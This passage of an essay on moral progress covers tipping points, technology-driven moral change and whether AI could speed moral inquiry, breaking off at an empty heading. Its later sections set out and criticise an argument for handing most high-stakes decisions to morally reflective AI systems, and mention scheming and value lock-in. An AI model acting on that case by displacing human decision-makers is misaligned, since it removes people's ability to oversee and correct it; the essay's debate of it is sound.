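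A similar example shows how a gradual cause can have a sudden effect. Suppose 100 villagers follow a custom, and each will give it up once 25 others reject it. Every year one follower dies and a newcomer who rejects the custom moves in. After 24 years, 24 people reject the custom and 76 follow it. The next year, the 25th newcomer arrives and the remaining 75 followers all give it up. Newcomers arrive at the same rate throughout, but about three-quarters of the change happens in that one year.

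Anyone who knew the villagers' thresholds could predict that year. The economist Timur Kuran explained why people usually cannot make such predictions. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people who fear disapproval misrepresent what they want, which he called "preference falsification". Everyone then overestimates how much support the existing order has. That order can seem secure until a few people speak out and others discover that they are not alone. Kuran used this to explain why the fall of communist governments in 1989 surprised even their opponents.

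Americans underestimated support for same-sex marriage. In November 2012, 53 per cent favoured it, but only 30 per cent thought that most Americans did. This fits Kuran's account only in part, because people who tell a pollster what they think are not hiding it from everyone. No cascade followed either. By 2020, 67 per cent favoured it and 48 per cent thought that most Americans did, so the gap had narrowed only from 23 points to 19.

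Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a small minority could change a larger group's convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each gave it a name. Both earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people secretly working for them, who pushed a different name.

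In five groups, this committed minority made up less than 25 per cent of the members, and on average only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the minority was 25 per cent or more, and most of the other members switched. A minority of 31 per cent won over everyone. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

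Centola remarked in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that at 24 per cent "you don't see very much effect", so campaigners may give up when they are close to winning. But the experiment did not locate the tipping point that exactly, because the largest minority that failed was 21 per cent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. The more precise estimate, 24.3 per cent for large populations, comes from a computer model. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, and Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to be universal.

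The players also had no reason to care which name won, whereas a slave-owner stood to lose a fortune. When Centola and colleagues added a bias towards the old convention to their model, a slightly larger minority could still tip the group to a new one. That makes tipping more plausible where people are attached to their habits, but the experiment did not test whether people would give up something that mattered to them.

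Foot-binding fits this kind of model well, because each family needed others to stop too. American opinion on same-sex marriage fits it badly, because support had already passed 25 per cent when Gallup began asking and then rose slowly for a quarter of a century. But answering a poll does not make supporters a committed minority, and people can change their minds about same-sex marriage without needing others to do the same.

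Tipping points also work in either direction, so a minority large enough to end a cruel custom might be large enough to bring one back. Centola and colleagues suggested that their results could apply to governments that plant people in online discussions to change what others talk about.

### Was it progress?

A sceptic can accept that all these changes happened and still deny that they show moral progress. One reason is that people tend to remember the moral revolutions that succeeded. America banned alcohol in 1920 after a decades-long moral campaign, and lifted the ban in 1933. If the ban had survived, philosophers might now discuss it alongside the abolition of slavery. Klenk and colleagues suspect selection bias in the literature, since nearly all its examples are changes that the writers seem to approve of. An exception is Baker, who also counts the medical ethics of Nazi Germany as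 a revolution, though a terrible one.

Trends in surveys are less likely to come from hand-picked examples, because researchers choose the questions before they know how opinion will change. Sauer cites the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, and says that each generation has been more liberal than the last and that people have kept these attitudes as they aged. But forty years is a short time in moral history, and calling the trend progress assumes that liberal values are better.

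Reversals are harder to dismiss. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026. That is 4.5 points a year, more than twice the rate at which national support had risen. Newsday (2026) described the national decline as slight but striking, given how dramatically American views had shifted over the previous few decades. The treatment of abortion in the United States has changed direction more than once. According to Baker, American society tolerated abortion in early pregnancy until doctors campaigned against it in the nineteenth century. The Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022. These changes cannot all have been improvements, whichever side is right.

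Sauer expects setbacks and claims only that the long-term trend is upward. His theory would be too easy to defend if he could call any decline a setback, but he says that a history drifting at random between improvement, stagnation and decline would count against it. The spread of laws against slavery to nearly every country in two centuries looks more like a trend than random drift, but the record on abortion does not.

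There is also no agreed unit for adding up moral gains and losses. Sauer concedes that factory farming is a tremendous moral regress, and that it may even cancel out all the gains in human life, depending on how much animal suffering counts. Even poverty alone is hard to measure. According to figures he discusses, about 10 per cent of people are poor if the line is roughly one dollar a day, but 60 per cent are poor if it is four dollars. Sauer replies that nearly everyone was poor in the past by either standard, and that a fall in infant mortality does not depend on where anyone draws a line. This is a good defence of progress on particular measures, but without a common unit, nobody can say whether moral progress as a whole has been smooth or has come in jumps.

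Sceptics also object that people judge the past by the standards of the present, so the present is bound to look better. Sauer answers that scientists judge old theories by present standards too, and that today's moral standards developed from criticism of earlier ones. He compares the process to a society of chess players who gradually adopt the rules of poker because chess works badly for many of them. British abolitionists fit this description, since they often appealed to Christian beliefs that many slave-owners shared.

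However, a new standard is not better just because people reached it through experience. Americans who turned against same-sex marriage after 2022 had lived with the standard they rejected, and could also say they had learned from it. Anyone who calls a change progress therefore has to defend the standard itself. The case against slavery can rest on the harm it did to the people it deprived of their freedom, their earnings and often their children. People in 1787 could understand that standard, and enslaved people already understood it before the abolition committee formed in London.

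## How technological and moral change affect each other

If a moral singularity accompanied the technological one, the two could be connected in three ways. New technology might cause the moral change. Morality might change too slowly to keep up with technology. Or people might need to change their morality before anyone builds machines more intelligent than humans.

A break in morality would count as a second singularity only if it went further than the new technology pushed it, or happened without that push. If machines took over all paid work within five years, people would have to rewrite their rules about who deserves an income. They might do so very quickly, but speed alone would not make the change a second singularity, because they would still be adapting to the technological one.

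### How technology changes morals

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways technology changes what people think is right and how they act. It covers moral change rather than moral progress.

Technology can add options. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a patient's body working after the brain had stopped, which made it possible to save organs that would otherwise have been lost. Doctors then had to ask whether doing this was morally acceptable. Most ethicists eventually agreed that it was, preferably with prior consent, and "brain death" became a new definition of death. A new option can also take away an excuse. Before mobile phones, being out was a good excuse for missing a call.

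Technology can also change how much money, effort or risk an existing option involves. Insulting a stranger is less risky online, where he can't easily retaliate, while breaking a religious rule is riskier for a girl whose neighbours all carry cameras.

Three more mechanisms work through relationships. Technology can create new relationships, such as those between people on different continents or between people and robots. It can change what people expect of one another, as when email led employers to expect answers in the evening. It can also shift power. For example, the sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salespeople became more honest once customers could compare prices online and end an unpleasant negotiation by hanging up the phone.

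The last mechanism is perception. Ultrasound images show a foetus as a separate being. Parents who already thought of it as a child may feel more strongly that they must protect it, while other parents may see a patient whose disease they could prevent by ending the pregnancy.

The ultrasound example shows that the same device can push people in different directions. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that the moral effects of a technology depend partly on people's concepts. For example, the ventilator alone could not settle whether surgeons may remove a heart, because they also needed a concept of death that could apply to a body that was still warm.

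Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, looked for such effects across whole societies. They define a technomoral revolution as a radical change in a society's morally significant practices in which technology plays a noteworthy role. They reject technological determinism, the view that a society's technology determines its culture and norms, and treat technology as one cause among several.

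One of their cases is the end of duelling in Britain. Fighting with swords took years of training, which mostly aristocrats had. Pistols took less skill, which may help explain how duelling spread to tradesmen. In Appiah's account, duelling lost its honour because tradesmen took it up. But the evidence is disputed. The historian Robert Shoemaker found that the share of London duellists who were not gentlemen rose, but that the vast majority were still gentlemen in the last quarter of the eighteenth century.

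Technology can also change morality over centuries without any visible break, as the plough did. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with hoes and is harder to combine with childcare, so men did most of it while women worked at home. Economists found that cultures which used ploughs before industrialisation still have fewer women in paid work and in parliament, even after allowing for income, religion and other differences. The effect is fairly small, but it has outlasted the farming that produced it.

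### The contraceptive pill

The pill is a better test of whether technology can cause a sudden moral change, because its history has clear dates. It began with a moral aim. Margaret Sanger opened the first American birth control clinic in 1916, breaking state law, and in 1950 she persuaded the heiress Katherine McCormick to pay for research on an oral contraceptive. Researchers began testing hormones as contraceptives in 1954, and the Food and Drug Administration approved the first pill in 1960.

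The pill greatly reduced the risk of pregnancy. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) gives yearly pregnancy rates for typical users of 3 per cent with the pill, 12 per cent with condoms and 20 per cent with a diaphragm. If the risk stays the same each year, the chance of becoming pregnant at least once during a four-year medical degree is about 11, 40 and 59 per cent respectively. A woman who wanted to be a doctor no longer had to choose between avoiding sex and running a large risk of having to leave her degree.

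Married women took up the pill quickly, and by 1965, 41 per cent of wives under 30 who used any contraception were on it. Young single women had to wait for the law to change, because before the late 1960s no state allowed a doctor to prescribe the pill to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent. Some women pretended to be engaged to get it. Most states had lowered the age of majority to 18 by 1972, partly because the Vietnam War had led people to think that the young had earned more rights. By 1976, 73 per cent of single women aged 18 and 19 who had ever used contraception had taken the pill.

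Women's lives changed at about the same time. The share of first-year law students who were women rose from 10 per cent in 1970 to 36 per cent in 1980. Almost half of the female graduates born in 1950 married before they were 23, but fewer than 30 per cent of those born in 1957 did.

Goldin and Katz estimated how much of this the pill had caused by comparing graduates from states where minors could get it with those from states where they could not. They could do this because states had changed their laws at different times and for reasons that had little to do with contraception. Access to the pill lowered the share who married before 23 by 2 to 3 percentage points. That was between a quarter and just over a third of the total fall between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s.

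Access to abortion may have mattered more than the pill. Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, agreed that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution but found no good evidence that it substantially changed when women married or had children. From her estimates, she attributed those changes to easier access to abortion. In an earlier draft, *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, she objected that Goldin and Katz had accounted for whether abortion was legal but not for whether minors could consent to it. This objection is serious because legalising abortion may not help a seventeen-year-old who needs her parents' permission.

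Feminism also encouraged women to aim for careers, and the American government began to enforce its ban on sex discrimination at work in the early 1970s. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of the pill because they all reached the same generation at the same time. Sexual morals had also begun to loosen in the 1920s, well before the pill, in what some scholars call the first sexual revolution.

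Opinion about premarital sex changed much more slowly than the pill spread. According to surveys that Hopster and colleagues cite, 29 per cent of Americans in the early 1970s thought sex before marriage was "not wrong at all", and 55 per cent did by the 2010s. The share rose by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, less than half the average rate at which support for same-sex marriage grew between 1996 and 2022. Opinion may have changed faster in the 1960s, which these figures don't cover, but it was still changing fifty years after the pill went on sale.

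The pill also helped to make births outside marriage more respectable, an effect that nobody had planned. Marina Adshade, an economist whose work Danaher and Sætra discuss, argues that as sex outside marriage became acceptable, more unmarried couples had children because they used no contraception or it failed. As unmarried parents became common, the stigma against them weakened.

The whole sequence looks like adaptation. Sanger's moral aim was older than the pill, and the pill spread only as fast as the law allowed. A technology that spread much faster might change conduct within months, but the change would still follow from the technology. It would be more than adaptation if the new morals kept developing after people had adjusted. The weaker stigma against unmarried parents is a small example, but a few such changes fall far short of a singularity.

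### When morality falls behind

In *Social Change* (1922), the classic account of slow adjustment, the sociologist William Ogburn argued that a society's tools and machines usually change first, and that the customs and laws that depend on them catch up later. He called the delay "cultural lag". His best-known example is industrial accidents. By about 1870, American factories and railways were injuring large numbers of workers, but an injured worker still had to sue his employer under rules suited to small workshops, and he could lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident. States began passing lasting workers' compensation laws only in 1911.

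Ogburn also thought, as Kurzweil later did, that invention speeds up because inventions build on earlier ones. This makes even a constant lag more serious. Suppose that technology raises one serious moral problem in the first decade, two in the second, four in the third and so on, and that a society takes thirty years to settle each. The number of unsettled problems then doubles every decade, from seven after three decades to fourteen after four and twenty-eight after five, even though the society settles each problem as quickly as before.

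Such a backlog could become a disaster, but it would not be a moral singularity, because morality fails to accelerate. Closing the gap between customs and technology is also not always progress. When new devices make it easier to spy on people, a society can restrict the devices or stop caring about privacy, and either response makes customs fit the technology again. A theory of lag can identify the mismatch, but deciding whether the customs or the technology should change requires a separate argument.

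### Persson and Savulescu on moral enhancement

In a 2008 article and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that the gap has biological causes that new laws will not easily fix.

1. It is easier to do great harm than great good. Most drivers could kill several people by swerving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many.
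2. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, they feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause, and large numbers of victims hardly move them.
3. Modern science allows a few people to harm millions, for instance with engineered germs. It also allows millions of people to do great harm together, as they do by changing the climate.
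4. Further gains in knowledge and intelligence will increase these powers.
5. Moral education works too slowly and unreliably to keep up.
6. People should therefore urgently look for biomedical ways to make human beings more altruistic and more just.

Persson and Savulescu did not claim that such treatments already existed, but they pointed to early evidence that some drugs and hormones affect trust and cooperation. In 2008 they wrote that a safe and effective treatment should probably be compulsory, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to want it.

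The bioethicist John Harris objected in 2011 that this would threaten the freedom to do wrong. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings able to stand "though free to fall". If a treatment made people unable to choose evil, Harris argued, they would deserve no credit for being good. He also doubted that stronger feelings would make people behave better, because deciding what to do takes judgement, which he thought education and sharper reasoning were more likely to improve.

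Persson and Savulescu replied that a kind person who could never bring herself to torture anyone is no less free than a cruel one. People who became like her through treatment would still act for reasons, as she does. They also argued that freedom is only one value among several. In a story set in 2045, they imagined a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. The machine makes the would-be murderer change his mind. They accepted that he loses some freedom but thought the lives saved would be worth it.

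Harris's objection works well against the God Machine, because the would-be murderer no longer controls his own decision. It is much weaker against a drug that helps people notice others' distress, since they can still ignore it. Forcing people to take the drug would violate their freedom in a more ordinary way, by overriding their consent.

His doubts about feelings have some support. Early studies suggested that the hormone oxytocin makes people more trusting, but Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found in 2011 experiments that it also led people to favour their own group. Oxytocin would then strengthen one of the biases that Persson and Savulescu blamed. Later researchers have questioned whether much of the work on oxytocin is reliable, so it does not strongly support either side.

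### Better people or better institutions

Another objection is that institutions protect people better than good dispositions do. A rough calculation shows why this might be true of attacks by a few people. Suppose that one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would release it is about 0.1 per cent. If ten million have the means, about ten would do so, and an attack is almost certain.

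A treatment that cured half of these people would leave five, and the chance of at least one attacker would still be above 99 per cent. To lower that chance to 1 per cent, the treatment would have to work on 999 in every 1,000, including those who tried to avoid it. Controls on laboratories and materials would do better if they cut the number of people with the means to attack back to a thousand, even if nobody became kinder.

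Climate change is a more promising case for moral enhancement, because the outcome depends on how millions of people live and vote. Persson and Savulescu can fairly say that if voters care too little about future generations, democratic institutions will not protect them. But people have solved a similar problem without changing human nature. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and their production has since fallen by about 99 per cent.

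Industry found substitutes for those chemicals fairly cheaply, whereas fossil fuels are much harder to replace. This difference fits the philosopher Nigel Pleasants's argument that moral criticism of a practice becomes much more effective once a workable alternative exists, as wage labour did for slavery. Hopster and colleagues apply his argument to meat. Meat grown without animals might be such an alternative for people who dislike factory farming but like the taste of meat. Technology can reduce the moral effort that a good outcome requires, so not every invention has to widen the gap between human morals and human power.

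Moral enhancement is the idea in this debate that comes closest to a moral singularity. A treatment that made most people far more altruistic within a decade would cause a jump in moral behaviour well beyond the slow adjustment that Ogburn described. But no known treatment comes near this, and a single treatment that worked once would not lead to runaway moral improvement. Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement as a defence against dangerous technology.

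### Should the moral change come first?

Robinson wanted the moral change to come first. In the essay published by bbv consultancy, he suggested that people should have reached a global agreement on the ethical premises of AI before they began to develop it. He regretted that AI was creating a need for better ethics instead of being guided by them. He also suggested spending more on radical ethical change than the world spends on all digital technology.

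Taken literally, Robinson's proposal would postpone advanced AI indefinitely. He considered some ethical positions virtually impossible to reconcile, so requiring everyone to agree first would let the holders of any one position block it. Vinge's point about competition also applies, since less scrupulous countries might not wait. According to Ettlin, Robinson also thought the driving forces behind AI were stuck in ethical systems unchanged since the Middle Ages, and that AI might offer people a way out of them. If people need AI to change their ethics, they cannot complete that change before building it, as his proposal requires.

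The ethics of a technology are also hard to work out before it exists. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that technologies such as the contraceptive pill and the early pregnancy test disrupt morality partly by making people unsure what is right and prompting them to inquire. A society that insisted on finishing this inquiry before a technology arrived would lack much of the experience that normally informs it.

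However, some moral decisions can come first. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume but kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. They only had to agree that some experiments were too dangerous to do without precautions, and could still disagree about God or the purpose of life.

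This suggests a more practical version of Robinson's proposal, in which the right order depends on whether people could undo a mistake. People can release a new messaging app, learn from experience and change the rules later. But they may not get that chance with a machine that might escape human control for good, so the rules and the means of enforcing them have to come first. In 2002, Bostrom made a related proposal called "differential technological development", in which people would try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, without trying to stop technology altogether.

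Asking which change should come first also overlooks that people in the same society change at different times. Sanger's morals changed decades before the pill existed, and most Americans' morals changed decades after it did. A small group with unusual moral views can decide what gets built, and everyone else then adapts to it. The values of the people who design and pay for advanced AI may therefore matter long before the public reaches any agreement.

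Of the three relations, only a moral transformation that came first could be fully independent of the technological singularity. But it would then resemble the singularity much less, because people would have changed their own morals by existing means, without superhuman minds, and anyone living through it could have followed the arguments. It would be a moral revolution, perhaps a larger one than abolition. The agreements people have reached before a dangerous technology arrived have been far more modest. The one at Asilomar, for example, covered a single kind of experiment.

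## Whether moral progress could speed itself up

In a moral counterpart of Good's intelligence explosion, each improvement would have to help produce the next one, and produce it sooner. A sudden reform is not enough, however large it is. Parliament's ban on the slave trade in 1807, for example, did not halve the time until the next reform.

Moral progress can speed itself up only if growth in some quantity, such as the number of moral errors that people have found and corrected, helps people increase it further. As with AI research, each doubling of inputs also has to yield at least a doubling of outputs, many times over. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought argue that most new technologies fail this test because they raise productivity only once. Many moral inventions probably fail for the same reason. A country can free its press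 only once, even though a free press may help reformers expose every kind of abuse.

### The escalator of reason

Reasoning is the best-known candidate for a moral feedback loop. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) called reasoning "inherently expansionist" because people who have learned to ask for reasons tend to keep asking. He also compared it to an escalator, which people step onto without knowing where it will take them.

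Singer retells a story from the Greek historian Herodotus. Darius, the king of Persia, asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they refused at any price. He then asked some Indians, who did eat their dead parents, what would persuade them to burn the bodies instead, and they begged him not to mention anything so horrible. Someone who hears such stories may start to see her own customs as one set among many and then ask what justifies them, as Socrates did in Athens.

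Singer wrote that nobody can predict when a new Socrates will appear. Generations may pass without progress until someone has a better idea, which later thinkers take as their starting point. This process preserves each gain but does not make the next one come sooner. If a great moral critic appeared once a century on average and people remembered everything the critics taught, progress would be permanent but no faster in the tenth century than in the first.

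Moral progress could speed itself up if moral gains produce more critics. Singer notes that defenders of custom have often crushed dissent more successfully than the Athenians did. A society that comes to think it wrong to punish people for their opinions will hear from more of its critics, who may point out further errors. But if it used to silence 90 of every 100 critics, tolerance can increase the number it hears at most tenfold.

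Steven Pinker made the stronger claim, quoted in Big Think, that there was a "moral Flynn effect", in which an "accelerating escalator of reason" carried people away from violence. The ordinary Flynn effect is the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. According to IdeaFestival's *Our broad, sober, rational, far-reaching sympathies*, Pinker argued that schooling made people better at abstract thought, which made them morally better. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel was uneasy about how flattering this argument is to highly educated liberals.

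For Pinker's escalator to speed itself up, moral improvement would also have to improve schooling. It has to some extent, because people who came to see girls and the poor as equals had a reason to send them to school. That effect weakens once nearly every child goes. IQ scores have also stopped rising or begun to fall in several rich countries, including Norway and Denmark.

The expansion of moral concern that Singer describes also has a limit. Once people give equal weight to the interests of every being that has interests, they cannot extend their concern any further, although they may still have much work to do in applying the principle.

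### Testimony from people outside

People who gain a voice may describe wrongs that those in power had never noticed. Carmita Wood left a job at Cornell University because of a professor's unwanted advances. In 1975, women organising in her support compared their own experiences and named them "sexual harassment". The philosopher Miranda Fricker used the case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) to show how people can suffer a wrong their society has no words for.

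The women could compare experiences partly because earlier reforms had brought more of them into universities and offices. Naming sexual harassment then helped bring about further reform. In 1986 the Supreme Court accepted that it could be unlawful discrimination, which gave women more protection if they stayed in their jobs and complained.

Inclusion can therefore speed itself up at first, but it slows as fewer people remain excluded. If people with a voice win one for others whenever the two groups come into contact, the number of people with a voice follows another S-curve, growing slowly when few people have one, fastest when half do, and slowly again when few are left without one.

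Newly included groups may also keep others out. New York's constitution of 1821 dropped the property test for white voters but set one of $250 for black voters. Some of those with the most at stake, such as animals and future generations, cannot testify.

### Moral inquiry by machines

The number of people with the time and ability to think hard about ethics is one of the limits on both processes, and machines could remove it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if recent trends continue until AI systems match human researchers, AI research effort will keep growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent a year for human research effort. They calculate that a 600-fold rise in total effort over ten years would bring a century of technological progress in that decade, even though ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work.

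MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can make much progress by reasoning and need few slow experiments. Much of moral philosophy fits that description. AI systems might eventually outperform people at ethical reasoning, a prospect they call "automated wisdom".

They are less hopeful that people would keep up. They ask readers to imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years, including the spread of human rights, decolonisation and the animal rights movement, but also fascism and Maoism. If technology sped up tenfold and people did not, it would be as if everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day throughout that century. People might automate wisdom and then "choose not to listen to the results".

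The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks people probably would not listen and concludes in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that machines should decide.

1. AI systems could become more virtuous than people, as well as more intelligent and much faster.
2. The value of the long-term future depends on hard moral questions, and a wrong answer to any of several could lose most of it.
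3. If machines found the right answers, people would ignore the ones they disliked.
4. People should therefore hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that keep reflecting on ethics and revise their values when they find good reasons.

He does not want this to happen yet. Developers would first need strong evidence that the systems were not scheming and were good at philosophy. The systems would also have to hold stable preferences, far exceed human intelligence and prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as how to run a company. In one version of the plan, humans would keep the solar system and the systems would decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

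Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by no particular moral view would have less than a tenth of the value of a compromise between reasonable views, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. He gives reasons to expect large gaps but doesn't calculate these figures. His third premise implies that most people would not change, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that machines will speed up *human* moral progress.

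### What ProgressGym measured

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to teach machines how morality changes, using the historical record. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English. They trained a copy of Meta's Llama 3 language model, in each of two sizes, on the texts of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The resulting eighteen models stood in for people of those periods. They used thousands of questions to score each model on nineteen dimensions, such as how it chose between moral rules in a dilemma.

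Other AI systems then had to keep up with the values of each century, anticipate the values of later ones, and interact with a simulated population without holding back its development. Some systems retrained on each century's preferences in turn, while others projected the trend forwards and trained on the projection.

Projection made little difference to the best scores. On the task of anticipating later values, the best score was 31.3 with projection and 31.7 without it. On the interactive task, the best score was 39.0 with projection and 38.6 without it. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and report that their historical models had only a limited ability to reflect real trends in values.

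The scoring also does not distinguish progress from other change. Qiu and colleagues deliberately made no assumption about which direction of change is better, and rewarded systems for being close to the values of later centuries. If cruelty had become more popular in some century, a system would have earned credit for predicting it.

### Moral answers are hard to check

An engineer can time a new chip to check whether it is faster, but a machine that decides it is wrong to create short but happy lives has no comparable way to test that conclusion. If the conclusion is mistaken, many later generations of machines might go on refining it.

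In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60 per cent chance, roughly, that people could in principle build AI that answers the important moral questions correctly. He proposes an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of these systems grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people and machines being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce.

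Small errors could add up across generations. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of judging the next one correctly, the chance that fourteen in a row all judge correctly is below half. Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough. The Google DeepMind experiment on moral arguments supports his doubt a little, since a model trained on its own judgements became more consistent but not a better judge.

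Carl Shulman has suggested a different plan, which Adelstein finds more promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways and see which do best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts. They would then ask the most accurate systems moral questions. This avoids relying on the systems to assess their own reasoning, but a system could forecast elections very accurately and still start from bad moral assumptions. Adelstein accepts that better reasoning might only make such a system's beliefs more consistent.

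Human philosophers have no experimental check either. A commenter in the forum thread *@William_MacAskill, I’m curious which (if any) of the following is your position?* argued that AI systems that match the best human philosophers on familiar problems would be no more likely than them to go wrong on new ones. That may be true of a single judgement. But human philosophers make their mistakes slowly, where critics can see them, while machines could take thousands of steps before anyone had time to examine the results.

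Some moral claims can be partly tested, because people can try a new rule and see what happens. For example, anyone who predicted that same-sex marriage would discourage men and women from marrying each other could later check the marriage figures. This kind of evidence takes years to arrive, however fast a machine can think.

### Reflection may not lead to one place

Singer thought that rational, social beings would tend towards impartiality even in a remote galaxy. Taylor, in *Is a Philosophical Ethics Possible?*, also compared ethical reasoning to an escalator but stressed how hard it is to choose between competing systems of ethics, a difficulty that impartiality does not remove.

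Suppose one world contains 1,000 people whose lives are barely good, with a welfare of 1 each, and another contains 100 people with a welfare of 9 each. On the "total view", which adds up everyone's welfare, the larger world is better, by 1,000 to 900. On a "critical-level view", a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some level, say 5, and lowers the world's value if its welfare is below that level. The larger world then scores −4,000 and the smaller one 400. Both views are impartial, but they rank the worlds in opposite orders. If no further argument can settle which view is right, faster inquiry will produce more sophisticated arguments for both.

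Adelstein's answer is to trust machines where independently trained systems agree and, if there are no moral truths to find, to have them seek a compromise. For example, if half of all people would accept the total view after careful reflection, it would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of moral theories. Such a compromise might settle disputes fairly, but it gives up the idea of getting ever closer to moral truth. Agreement between systems is also weak evidence if they learned from the same texts.

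Developers could also produce agreement by accident. Forethought's summary of the podcast warns that rejecting moral conclusions because they seem weird could lock in something mediocre. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks AI systems need to be good at the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, because people use philosophy to extend their concepts to new situations. His standard would allow surprising conclusions, but developers would have to distinguish what people would endorse after long reflection from what people like now.

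### Deference without understanding

Even if a machine's moral judgement were reliable, accepting its verdicts might not make people morally wiser. In a 2009 example from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys meat but begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is. Hills allows that Eleanor may now *know* that eating meat is wrong, but says Eleanor does not understand why. She could not explain the reasons to anyone else or work out whether they also apply to oysters.

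The animals she stops eating still benefit, which is a good reply if outcomes matter most. Adelstein adds that giving people a veto over a wiser machine would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But even a beginner can confirm that Carlsen plays better, because the rules of chess define winning, while people would find it much harder to confirm that a machine was morally superior.

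Deference would also weaken the feedback among people. A million people like Eleanor would obey the right rule without being able to find the next error or notice when the machine made one. A machine could instead set out the main positions, with the best objections to each, and let people decide for themselves. They would reach conclusions more slowly but get better at it.

### Values fixed too early

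Moral progress could speed up for a while and then stop for good because someone had fixed the values in force at the time, which is called "value lock-in". MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rulers have always depended on supporters whose loyalty might waver. A regime could instead give its values to AI soldiers and officials and copy those values unchanged, as people have long copied scriptures. Machine-enforced treaties might bind two countries even after both regretted them.

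Qiu and colleagues worry about a milder form of lock-in that could happen without a dictator. Language models learn people's current preferences and pass them on to millions of users, who then produce the text and ratings used to train the next models.

Handing decisions to machines could also cause lock-in. Adelstein wants the machines to keep revising their values, and he tells people who fear where this might lead that values will either stay fixed or drift. Fixing today's values would be like letting the ancient Egyptians fix theirs for everyone who came later. If values drift, those of the distant future will look alien anyway, so he thinks it would be better if careful reflection guided the change.

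A society can also fix a few values and leave the rest open. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity, but lets legislators change most other things. Adelstein considers this kind of partial lock-in and says it amounts to his own compromise, in which human values govern the region around Earth. But his compromise would protect many values in one region, while partial lock-in would protect a few values everywhere.

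He also wants an early handover to be reversible through some legal process. That is sensible while people are unsure about the machines, but it returns the final decision to the people who, by his account, ignore moral advice they dislike.

### Discovery and adoption

A moral insight changes how people live only after they accept it, unless machines take over the decisions. Suppose an insight takes 50 years to discover and another 50 to spread. If machines make discovery 100 times faster but the spread takes just as long, the total falls from 100 years to 50.5, and even instant discovery would only cut it to 50.

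| Years to discover | Years to adopt | Total | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 1.98 times |
| 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25.5 | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 18 times |

The equal split may give discovery too much weight. The Germantown Quakers protested against slavery 145 years before Parliament voted to free the enslaved people in its colonies. The Minnesota couple asked for a marriage licence 45 years before the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Faster philosophy could not have shortened either delay, because people had already reached the moral conclusion when it began.

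The calculation covers only one insight, though, and a society can adopt several at once. If machines produced a new insight every six months and each took 50 years to spread, people would eventually be adopting two a year, a hundred times the old rate. They would also be arguing about a hundred reforms at once, which legislatures, campaigners and working voters could hardly manage.

Whether moral progress could speed itself up depends on what each discovery requires. If people have to live with one reform before they can see what is wrong with it, each round of discovery and reform takes at least 50 years. If machines can build on insights that nobody has adopted, they will be about a hundred insights ahead by the time the public accepts the first. Machines' moral knowledge would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in how people live.

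### What could speed up adoption

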